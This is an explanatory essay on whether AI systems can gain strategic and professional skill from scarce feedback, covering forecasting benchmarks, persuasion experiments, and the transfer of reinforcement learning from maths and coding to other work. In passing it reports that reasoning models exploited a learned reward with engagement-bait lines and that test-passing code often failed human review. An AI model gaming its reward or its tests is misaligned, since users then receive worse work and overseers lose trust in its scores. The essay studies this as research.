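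The experiments leave out other parts of a campaign too:

- **Opposition.** The experiments did not include a second persuader to argue the other side of the same issue. In an election, the rival party could use the same AI and prepare answers to its arguments, much as attackers trained against KataGo.
- **Attention.** Participants were paid to take part. Conversations in the first three experiments with experts had a median length of 14 minutes, and few voters may want to spend that long discussing policy with a chatbot.
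- **Trust.** The persuaders were strangers. Friends, doctors and local politicians may do better with people who know them.
- **Stakes.** Giving away part of a £1 bonus or signing a petition costs little. None of these experiments measured votes or large donations.

Better experiments could fill some of these gaps. Researchers could assign voters to months of conversations, with AI on both sides, and then check public records, which show who voted but not for whom. But a campaign also has to decide which voters to approach, which issues to raise and how to respond when the other side changes strategy. A system can learn what to say from thousands of conversations a week, but it gets feedback on those larger decisions only once, on election day.

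## Strategy and forecasting

Like a political campaign, a company entering a market or a government going to war gets only one result from which to judge its overall plan. Psychologists have long studied how well people learn from so little feedback. Their findings, which apply to both human strategists and machines, help explain why practice fails in some settings.

### Kind and wicked environments

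In his 2001 book *Educating Intuition*, the psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments from wicked ones. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful and connects each judgment to its outcome, while in a wicked one it is poor, misleading or missing. Chess is kind because every game ends in a clear result. Hogarth's example of a wicked environment is a New York hospital in the early 20th century, where a physician was famous for spotting typhoid before the symptoms were clear. He examined patients by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected the people whose illness he predicted, and every case seemed to confirm his skill.

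*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) made the idea more precise by comparing the setting where a person learns with the setting where the person later applies the lesson. An environment is kind if the two match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. Its running example is a manager who learns from past recruits how well a test predicts performance at work. The last column below adds similar cases from strategy.

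| Mismatch | The hiring manager | A similar case in strategy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some evidence is missing | Never sees how rejected candidates would have done | A company never sees how it would have done in the markets it avoided |
| The situation has changed | Does not notice that the strongest students have stopped applying | An army prepares for the weapons its enemy used in the last war |
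| The judgment affects the result | Gives the chosen candidates excellent mentors, so they do well | Headquarters gives its favourite project the most money and staff |
| The evidence is irrelevant | Judges candidates by their appearance | Investors judge a plan by how well its author presents it |

More data reduces random error but does not necessarily fix these mismatches. A company could study a million successful products, or train a network on them, and still not learn what they had in common with the failures.

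### When experience produces skill

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) names two conditions for trustworthy intuition. The environment must offer valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next, and people must have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with rapid and clear feedback. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, and Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition works, but they found that they mostly agreed.

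Experienced fire commanders meet both conditions, since a building usually gives some warning before it collapses. Stock pickers fail the first, because any public information that predicted a stock's price would already have changed the price. Kahneman and Klein say long-range political forecasting fails it too. They cite Philip Tetlock's 2005 study, in which highly educated and experienced experts forecast long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. They attribute this to the task rather than the experts. The 20th century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody could have worked out how, even with more computing power.

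Some parts of strategy, unlike stock picking, can be learned from experience. Kahneman and Klein class warfare with poker, as uncertain but with valid cues, so that good moves reliably improve the odds. A commander can learn where to place artillery from many engagements, but learning from experience when to start a war would take many wars. Kahneman and Klein think it is normal for professionals to have skill at some of their tasks and not others. They think this makes people overconfident, because success at the learnable tasks encourages them to trust their judgment on the rest.

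An unpredictable environment does not favour people over machines either. Kahneman and Klein describe a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared clinicians' judgments with those of simple formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and there was no clear difference in the other 65. People have trouble noticing weak cues and apply them inconsistently, whereas a formula always gives the same answer to the same case. The formulas were still often wrong, because they beat people at tasks that neither does well.

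### Counting the evidence

Suppose a strategist makes yes-or-no decisions and gets 55% of them right, where guessing would get 50%. Someone wants to check this with a test that a guesser would pass only 5% of the time and the real strategist would pass 80% of the time. The number of decisions needed is approximately

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 620

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. A guesser averages 310 correct out of 620 decisions and gets more than 330 right only 5% of the time. The strategist averages 341 and gets more than 330 right about 80% of the time.

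| True share of right decisions | Decisions needed | Time at ten decisions a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 52% | 3,900 | 390 years |
| 55% | 620 | About 60 years |
| 60% | 150 | 15 years |
| 70% | 37 | Under 4 years |

In training, AlphaZero used thousands of chips and finished 620 games of chess in less than half a second. A chief executive who makes ten major decisions a year would need 62 years to make that many. They will retire before anyone can tell whether a 55% success rate reflects skill or luck, and will know no better than anyone else which habits to keep. Real decisions give a little more information than a count of successes and failures, because some succeed or fail by a wide margin, but they also overlap and take years to play out.

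Selecting people with the best records makes the problem worse. If 1,000 executives guessed at ten yes-or-no decisions each, about 11 would get at least nine right by chance, and they would be the ones likely to write books about leadership.

### What machines can change

Software can increase the number of decisions. A thousand copies of one system, each running a small shop and making ten decisions a year, would together make 620 decisions in about three weeks. The copies can all learn from their pooled records, whereas human managers mostly learn from their own careers and from what others tell them.

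The copies' decisions have to be independent, though. If a recession ruins every expansion plan at once, a thousand failures carry little more information than one. When any two outcomes have a correlation of ρ, n of them are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.01, the 10,000 decisions that the shops make in a year are worth about 99, and a million would be worth no more than 100. At that rate, reaching 620 takes more than six years, provided that the years themselves are independent. Running more copies doesn't shorten the wait, because the missing ingredient is more years.

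More computing power does not remove three other limits. The result of a five-year investment is known only after five years. The results of options not taken stay hidden, unless the decisions are small and numerous enough for the randomised tests that advertisers use. Other people also change their behaviour in response, so a price cut that worked last year may start a price war once competitors expect it.

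Forecasting avoids much of the difficulty of building a simulator and a verifier, because an archive of dated news can simulate the conditions for a forecaster's research and the recorded outcome can be used to check the forecast automatically. An election, for example, usually goes ahead in the same way whatever a forecaster predicts. A program can therefore read the news from the day before a past election, make a forecast and compare it with the result. Its memory can then be cleared so that it can try again.

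### Training on resolved questions

Even a good forecaster will see many unlikely events happen, so the score has to reward honest probabilities, as the Brier score does. For a yes-or-no question, one version is the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no), and lower is better. If an event has a true probability of 70%, a forecaster who gives 70% averages 0.21, while one who gives 90% averages 0.25, the same as somebody who always answers 50%. Other projects, such as *Future-as-Label* (2026), use the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. This penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily, so *Future-as-Label* limits forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

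*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) trained a language model on 1,028 events from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on future events. The model forecast each event from several dates before the result was known. On each date it searched an archive of news published by then, read articles, could run calculations, and gave a probability for every possible outcome. Reinforcement learning then favoured the attempts with better Brier scores. Using several dates per event produced 3,965 exercises, and the model learned more than it did with one date per event, but the exercises still covered only 1,028 results.

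The test used 230 later events, from March to May 2026. Most had more than two possible outcomes, and this version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors over all of an event's possible outcomes.

| Forecaster | Most likely outcome correct | Brier score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 22.9% | 0.771 |
| Model before training | 41.6% | 0.731 |
| Model after training | 50.5% | 0.626 |

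Before training, the model often picked the right outcome but gave such poor probabilities that it scored only slightly better than a forecaster with no opinion. Training improved both its research and its use of what it found.

Trainers often divide each reward by the spread of rewards among attempts at the same question. This does no obvious harm in mathematics, but Ye and colleagues showed that in forecasting it changes which probability the training favours. By their formula, training pushes a model whose forecasts cluster around a correct 70% towards about 84%. Leaving the step out improved the probabilities and hardly changed how often the model picked the right outcome.

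The outcome of a new event is unknown when the trained model forecasts it, so the verifier is available only in training. The test results are therefore direct evidence that a skill learned from past outcomes can work without a verifier, at least on similar questions a few months later.

### Keeping the answers out

Testing a forecasting model on past questions is worthless if the results have already leaked into it, for example through its training data. Ye and colleagues avoided this by using a model released on 28 July 2025 and training it only on forecasts dated 1 August or later.

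When forecasting models are tested on questions that have already been resolved, it is hard to keep online search from revealing the answers. A model asked whether a minister will resign by June may find a page dated May that an editor later updated to call her "the former minister". *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which generates training questions from daily news, lists leakage through search among the known faults in such tests. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of several analyses, casts doubt on claims that models match the best human forecasters when those claims are based on resolved questions.

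The cleanest solution is to wait for questions to resolve. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes a model that finished training by 25 August 2026, on questions that resolved only after the team had created them. It was tested on markets that opened on or after 31 August. However, waiting favours questions that resolve quickly. The questions the team wrote itself resolved within three to seven days. A model can train on thousands of such questions in a season, but not on any that take ten years to resolve.

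Small differences in forecasting scores can also be due to chance. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports that a small model trained on more than 2,100 resolved questions scored slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 on 265 questions (0.254 against 0.256, where lower is better). If the two models' scores typically differ by 0.1 on a question, the standard error of the margin is three times the margin, and confirming the lead would take about 15,000 questions. The more useful finding is that the small model roughly matched the large one at about 5% of the running cost.

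### Scores against people

In the contests that *AI forecasting in 2026* covers, professional forecasters outscored AI bots in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though the gap in one quarter could have been chance. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said that its professionals still led and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027.

That summer the gap closed on some measures. The benchmark ForecastBench compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, it mixes questions from prediction markets with questions generated from databases, and nobody knows the answers when the forecasters respond. In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

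Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, raised the two main objections to the claim. *Not So Fast* fairly points out that the superforecasters' scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so comparing them with newer AI systems relies on statistical adjustment. An earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, notes that the questions resolved by then were mostly those with the shortest horizons.

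The other objection concerns the market questions, where entrants receive the current market price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared each entrant with that price. By 11 August, 527 forecasters had taken part, and 442 of them had scored worse than they would have by copying the price. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that none had beaten the price by more than luck could explain, though the superforecasters' median forecast and one AI system came close. A correction for 527 tests is strict and could have missed a small real advantage, but neither people nor machines have clearly shown that they can forecast these questions better than the market.

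On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, which had hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AIs came second and fifth. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The contest lasted four months, and its human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, so the result does not establish whether AI has overtaken Metaculus's professionals.

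The AI entrants seem to win by doing more work. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. The Cup also gives more points for being close to the truth for longer, which presumably suits a program that can check the news all night. Like the advantage formulas had over clinicians, the AI entrants' advantage comes from using weak evidence thoroughly and consistently.

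### From forecasts to decisions

A strategist needs to know what will happen if a company cuts its prices and what will happen if it doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based partly on conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions in the institute's tests about a year earlier. It also reports that experts think current systems are probably still worse at conditional forecasts than top superforecasters.

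Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. If voters turn to the opposition because the economy is already failing, the forecast "If the opposition wins, the economy will be bad" would be true even though electing the opposition did no harm. To separate cause from correlation, a forecaster can also condition on other facts, such as the present state of the economy. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which is too many to ask people about but manageable for software. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has tested how well it works.

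Testing causal forecasts in the real world is nearly impossible, because only one of the two futures happens. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on, so they can see both futures and check a causal forecast directly. The game thus serves as an exact simulator for testing the forecaster. This method assumes that a system is about as weak at causal questions in the game as in the world, which seems reasonable for a preliminary test.

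Long horizons are even harder. One idea is to build an AI with no knowledge of modern events and ask it to forecast them. This would test whether anything can forecast decades ahead, but the model would have to learn from much less text. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, thinks human judgment is still better over periods of years, but AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test.

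### Money as the score

Profit sums up a company's results in one number, and traders on prediction markets learn theirs quickly. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at the prediction market Kalshi by betting where its AI disagreed with the price. One of Preseen's developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

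The second figure is much less informative than it looks. It amounts to nearly sixteen doublings, and a gambler who staked everything on each of sixteen even bets in a row would win them all about once in 65,000 tries, so about fifteen in a million such gamblers would do as well by luck. The developer may be very good, but the best returns on record will include some lucky ones. FutureSearch's gain is more ordinary evidence, though it covers only three months. Profits of this kind also tend to disappear as more traders use similar systems, because their bets move the price.

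Running a business involves very different kinds of decisions. Banks now largely use algorithms to decide personal loans, which Kahneman and Klein regard as an unequivocal improvement, with fairer and faster decisions at lower cost. Personal loans have measurable results and many similar past cases, which the purchase of a rival bank lacks. A system could therefore keep improving at routine decisions without learning anything about rare, large ones, and yearly profit would not reveal the gap.

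Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) makes the strongest recent case that this dependence holds AI back. He argues that most skills require practice, and that for most tasks no record of practice exists. There is plenty of writing about negotiation but few complete records of negotiations, so training on that writing is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example wouldn't help if there are no examples, and he argues that simulation wouldn't help either, because customers reveal their preferences only when they face a real choice. He concludes that AI will have to work in the real economy to become superhuman at most tasks, and he expects that it eventually will.

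Reed's point about missing records fits drone design or the purchase of a rival bank well, but persuasion and forecasting less well. General-purpose models out-argued elite debaters with no special preparation beyond a good prompt, and Liang's winning forecaster had a tiny budget. Both tasks are mostly reading and writing, where Reed himself expects language models to do best, so these results don't show how such models would do at work that leaves few written records.

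### Human strategists

Human strategists have had no better opportunities to practice. They can't replay a merger, they rarely learn how the option they rejected would have turned out, and few make 620 comparable decisions in a lifetime. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that found that experienced stockbrokers, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. They also suspect that many of the gut decisions celebrated in business books owe more to luck than to genius.

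People also gain skill by studying history, borrowing from related problems, reasoning about what an opponent wants and talking to people who witnessed events. Language models can do the first three to some extent. They were trained on far more history than any general has read, and in the game Diplomacy a program planned well against human rivals using an imperfect model of their behavior. People are still better at collecting unwritten information, such as the mood in a negotiating room.

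Human strategists reached their present level with equally scarce feedback, so the scarcity does not show that machines can't match them. It does rule out AlphaZero's method, which went from random moves to superhuman play through millions of games against itself, for any decision that comes up only a few times in a generation. A machine might still do better than people by other means, such as wider reading, steadier judgment or a larger pool of records, and the human standard may not be very high. But proving it would be slow. If a machine got 60% of its strategic decisions right and a person got 55%, telling them apart would take about 1,200 decisions from each, or 120 years at ten a year.

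## Transfer from checkable to uncheckable tasks

Strategists get too little feedback to learn much from their own decisions, but a machine could practise on mathematics and programming, where work is easy to check, and then apply what it learned to a business plan. Researchers have tested a simple version of this idea by training a language model with reinforcement learning on one subject and measuring how its scores on others change.

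### Why practice might carry over

Before any reinforcement learning, a language model is pre-trained to predict huge amounts of text on nearly every subject. Practice on checkable problems may therefore only need to teach it to use what it has already learned, for example by planning, comparing approaches and going back over its mistakes. *Rethinking Verifiability* explains how this could happen. A model that detects a wrong step and returns to it earns more reward than one that carries on, so training strengthens an internal signal of whether an answer is right. The model keeps this signal after training and can use it to guide its reasoning on new problems.

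Training could also teach habits that suit only the grader. A model can earn reward on a contest problem with a correct short answer and a bad explanation, and on a coding task with an unreadable program that passes the tests.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, describe both possibilities with one formula. In their simplified theory, a model first picks a strategy z and then carries it out. Training on one problem changes its choice on a new problem as follows:

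new chance of z ∝ old chance of z × (p_after / p_before)ᶜ

Here p_before and p_after are the chances of choosing z on the training problem before and after training. The exponent c measures how similarly the model represents the two problems, and ∝ means the results need rescaling to add up to 1.

Suppose training raises a model's chance of deriving an answer from 20% to 80% and lowers its chance of trying out cases from 80% to 20%. On a new problem with c = 0.5, the model derived the answer 30% of the time and tried cases 70% of the time before training. The formula gives 63% and 37% after training. Training therefore roughly doubles the model's chance of picking the right strategy if only derivation works on the new problem, but roughly halves it if only trying cases works.

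The team also compared 16 answers from a model before maths training with 16 answers after it, on each of 240 questions. A language model sorted the answers by method. Training reduced the average number of methods per question from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method missing from the original model's 16 answers. Those methods may not be new to the model, because a method that the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

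### Maths training and other subjects

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open 14-billion-parameter model, only on mathematics, rewarding it for correct final answers. Cheng and colleagues later trained the same model and Google's Gemma 3 12B on problems from the same collection. The table gives scores in per cent before and after training.

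| Test | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, Cheng and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Advanced science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
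| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | – | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |

Every score rose in the 2025 results, which suggests transfer, but the 55-point gain in planning is doubtful. The two teams' trained Qwen models scored almost the same on planning, but the untrained model scored 10.7 in one study and 54.3 in the other. Against the 54.3 baseline, the gain is 12 points. The teams probably prompted the untrained model differently or read its answers differently.

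The later results are mixed. Outside mathematics, Qwen improved on 8 of Cheng and colleagues' 14 tests and Gemma on only 4. Gemma, like commercial models, had already been trained to follow instructions and chat, but this version of Qwen had not, so Qwen probably had more easy gains left. Qwen also became worse at refusing harmful requests, which the maths reward did nothing to prevent, and scored about 8 points lower on both tests of this.

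Transfer also takes increasing amounts of computing. The researchers fitted curves to Qwen's scores against the computing spent on maths training. In the simplest fit, each doubling of computing added about 3.9 points in contest mathematics and 0.9 in programming. If that rate continued, ten more points in programming would take about 2,500 times as much computing. Direct practice took far less. In a run of the same number of steps, adding 5,000 programming problems to the 48,000 maths problems raised Qwen's score on CodeContests, another programming test, from 23.6% to 30.2%. It also lowered the scores for tool use and following instructions a little further.

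Smaller experiments disagree even about whether training in one domain helps or harms performance in others. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), maths training raised a model's average score on puzzles from 9% to 24% but made it worse at programming. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that training in other subjects barely affected performance on logic and puzzles but improved it somewhat in science. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), the largest models got worse at a logic puzzle as their maths training went on. More encouragingly, *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) found that maths-trained models beat the models they were trained from on general reasoning tests, and *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) found that reasoning and programming scores held steady or rose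 slightly.

Skill does not always carry over, even within mathematics. *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained a small model on several related tasks and tested it on another of the same kind that it had not practised. The gain was 6.3% in arithmetic and 11.7% in algebra. *OMEGA* (2025) sorted problems into five levels of difficulty. Training on the two easiest levels improved a model's results on the third, but the model solved only 3% of the hardest problems before training, and training on the first four levels did not seem to raise that. This suggests that practice on exercises may not prepare a model for research, where the problems are harder than any exercise.

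### Imitation and repeated attempts

A trainer can also have the model imitate a stronger model's solutions. Both teams tried this with maths solutions from a larger Qwen model. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, imitation raised Qwen's contest mathematics score to 63.0%, compared with 33.1% for reinforcement learning. But imitation also lowered its programming score from 29.4% to 18.8% and its tool-use score from 30.9% to 4.1%. Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 public reasoning models and found that the training method was the best predictor of whether maths gains transferred. Models trained by reinforcement learning did consistently better outside mathematics than models trained by imitation.

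Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning keeps much of the original model's variety because it strengthens every strategy that reaches the right answer, while imitation strengthens only the strategy shown. Their results partly support this. Imitation hurt Gemma in far more subjects than it hurt Qwen, as one would expect if a teacher from the Qwen family demonstrates methods unlike Gemma's own.

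A model with a verifier can try a problem many times, so the same researchers also measured the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. Programming gives the clearest comparison, because a guess is very unlikely to pass a set of tests.

| Qwen's training | CodeContests solved in one attempt | CodeContests solved within 1,024 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.7% | 63.1% |
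| Mathematics | 25.8% | 63.7% |
| Mathematics and programming | 31.6% | 60.5% |

Training made the model's first attempt much better but left the range of problems it could solve almost unchanged. Someone with a reliable verifier could have got the same 63% by running the untrained model many times. On uncheckable tasks, there is no verifier to pick out the right answer from many attempts, so the improvement in first-attempt accuracy is what matters. Training did widen the range on at least one task, BoxNet, where the untrained model rarely succeeded. The share of BoxNet tasks solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51% after maths training and to 67% after training on both subjects.

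### Writing and conversation

All of these tests have answers that a program can mark. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) tested models on open-ended requests such as essay outlines and meal plans. They compared public models trained on mathematics with ordinary chat models and with chat models they had trained against a reward model. All the models compared have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Language models judged the answers.

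| Model | Chat (WildBench, −100 to 100) | Creative writing (0 to 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Llama family** | | |
| Ordinary chat model | −7.0 | 55.0 |
| Maths-trained: DeepSeek-R1-Distill | −10.2 | 60.0 |
| Reward model, answers directly | 42.0 | 83.6 |
| Reward model, reasons first | 50.4 | 84.3 |
| **Qwen family** | | |
| Ordinary chat model | 22.2 | 49.8 |
| Maths-trained: SimpleRL-Zoo | 4.9 | 53.2 |
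| Maths-trained: DeepSeek-R1-Distill | −29.8 | 40.1 |
| Maths-trained: OpenThinker2 | 15.8 | 68.4 |
| Reward model, answers directly | 37.4 | 72.6 |
| Reward model, reasons first | 46.3 | 75.6 |

Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that skills from checkable domains do not generalise well to open-ended tasks. The chat scores support this conclusion, since every maths-trained model did worse than the ordinary chat model of its family, but three of the four did better in creative writing. The comparison is also not tightly controlled, because different developers built the public models in different ways, and the two DeepSeek models learned by imitation, which damaged other skills in the controlled tests.

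The table gives clearer evidence about reasoning itself. Training against the reward model accounts for most of the improvement in chat, and writing out reasoning before each answer added another 8 or 9 points. Human judges also preferred the reasoning version in a small set of results. Long reasoning is therefore useful for writing an essay outline, but these models learned to use it well there by practising on ordinary requests and having each answer scored.

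Using a learned score for tasks that lack an exact verifier brings back the weaknesses of learned scores. When the researchers switched to a weaker reward model, the reasoning version of one Llama model fell from 38.1 to −5.9 on the chat test. Models that reasoned first also found subtler ways to exploit the reward, including lines that bait the reader into engaging. But when the researchers trained on equal numbers of chat requests and maths problems, both skills improved. A trainer can therefore keep the exact verifier for tasks that have one and add a learned score for the rest.

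### Passing tests and writing acceptable code

In programming, an automatic verifier can be compared with human judgment on the same work. Developers propose a change to a shared project, and its maintainers decide whether to merge it into the project. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has compared automatic and human verdicts twice.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. The model's code passed the hidden tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and judged none ready to merge as written.

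Eleven of the 15 attempts had failed the tests, so only the four that passed are evidence of a gap between passing tests and being mergeable. That is a small sample. A model whose passing code was mergeable half the time would still fail all four reviews about 6% of the time. The reasons for rejection are more informative. All four attempts lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make the passing attempts mergeable, about a third of the time the whole task took a developer.

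The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), is much stronger evidence. Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of these, so human review is a noisy verifier too.

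METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%. Even after this correction, the models' scores from the automatic tests were 24 percentage points higher than their scores from the maintainers, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some did not fix the reported problem.

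Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR looked for this error and found it in 1 of 27 issues, so the tests in its sample were mostly too generous.

The maintainers' acceptance rate rose with newer models, but probably 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. METR calls this difference weak evidence, and it shrinks to 4 points, with a very wide margin of error, when only the leading model at each date is counted. The step from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, which the tests don't measure. The developer may have trained for quality directly, or training on tests may have improved quality too, and METR's data cannot show which.

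METR also warns against treating the gap as a limit on what AI can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer normally revises a change after a maintainer comments on it. Better instructions might also fix many of the faults, and current models may do better than the newest one in the study, which dates from September 2025. Still, a system rewarded only by these tests in training would have received full reward for code that maintainers reject. The gap also helps explain METR's surprising finding from early 2025 that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI tools, even though the best models could already solve around half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified.

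### Professional work

Most office work has no tests. In 2025 OpenAI introduced GDPval, a benchmark covering 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers. According to *GDPval Benchmark Design*, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, and graders from the same occupation compared pairs of results without knowing their source.

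BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* reports that GPT-4o, released in 2024, matched or beat the human professional in 13.7% of comparisons. About 15 months later, the best performer in GDPval, OpenAI's study, was a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.1, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. Models therefore improved at expert-graded work in the same period that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became common. GDPval cannot show how much of the improvement came from that training, because developers also improved pre-training and reward models. OpenAI concedes that the tests should cover more industries and work that involves going back and forth with other people.

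Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, has published more recent scores from its own adaptation of GDPval. In September 2026, OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scored about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. By the usual Elo formula, Astra would win about 44% of comparisons between the two. Astra scored higher than Sol on a test of business software workflows (69% against 60%) and on questions about professional documents (31% against 27%), and it tied for first place in the company's programming index.

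A model can thus improve at programming and do worse on general office work. Astra took an average of 24 turns on each GDPval task, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 45 and two of Anthropic's models took 60, so Astra may have done worse because it did less work on each task rather than because it lost ability. These ratings compare models with each other, so they do not show how often Astra would beat a human professional.

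### Automating AI research

The heads of several AI companies expect progress in AI research to bring progress nearly everywhere else, but only some AI research has good verifiers. A program can check whether a new training method raises a benchmark score, but it can't easily check whether the new model will be better at running a restaurant.

Reed bases his case for practice in the real economy on this difference. The title of his essay, *The Goodhart Singularity*, refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. He imagines a data centre full of AI researchers, cut off from the rest of the world, who improve each new generation of models against their own benchmarks. The scores would rise without the models becoming more capable outside the data centre. On his account, automated research would produce rapid gains mainly in programming and in AI research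 itself.

Reed cites the uneven abilities of current models as evidence that skills transfer poorly. Models can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses. He also points to the training environments that AI companies buy. Mechanize, which sells them, describes each one as about a week's work for one engineer, meant to fix a single failure observed in a leading model. If skills transferred well, Reed suggests, companies would not need to buy training for them one at a time.

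Companies' purchases of exercises for particular skills are weaker evidence against generalisation than they seem, because a company that wants a skill soon would buy the matching exercises whether or not its models generalise. For example, adding programming problems to Qwen's maths training improved its programming far more efficiently than extra maths would have, even though maths training also transferred to some degree. Reed also overstates the SWE-bench result when he uses it to show that test scores can rise while the rate at which maintainers accept the code does not. METR found that both rose, though the acceptance rate lagged.

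Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is on the other side of this dispute. Reed, as a critic, attributes to him the view that progress in AI research will make other capabilities almost trivial to acquire, and that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within a decade. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel repeatedly asked him about generalisation, Amodei drew a comparison with the period of GPT-2, an early language model. Models of that time became more general when developers pre-trained them on broader collections of text. By analogy, reinforcement learning on enough different tasks might begin to produce general skill.

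Reed finds this analogy unconvincing, and the published experiments can't settle whether it holds. They train models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on one or two subjects, whereas Amodei's claim concerns much larger models that practise on a very wide range of tasks. At the smaller scale, Cheng and colleagues found that training on two subjects instead of one improved planning and science but worsened tool use and instruction following.

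One objection to Reed is that people manage in unfamiliar jobs by learning as they go. Automated researchers might design a model that learns as quickly and so needs little practice beforehand. Reed replies that they could not tell a good learning method from a bad one without trying it on varied real problems. They could do part of this inside the data centre by training a model on some checkable subjects and measuring how quickly it learns others, much as Huan and colleagues tested how maths training affects planning. A method that lets a model learn chemistry quickly after practising only mathematics and law would be promising, but it might still fail with customers or voters, who adapt to what the model does.

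Reed expects AI companies to respond by entering industries one at a time, or even by building factories and paying workers to wear cameras, to record work that nobody has written down. He also thinks that organisations with such records hold more power than they realise. It should eventually become clear who is right, because if skills transfer as broadly as Amodei expects, models will improve nearly as fast in industries that have shared no data with AI companies as in those that have.
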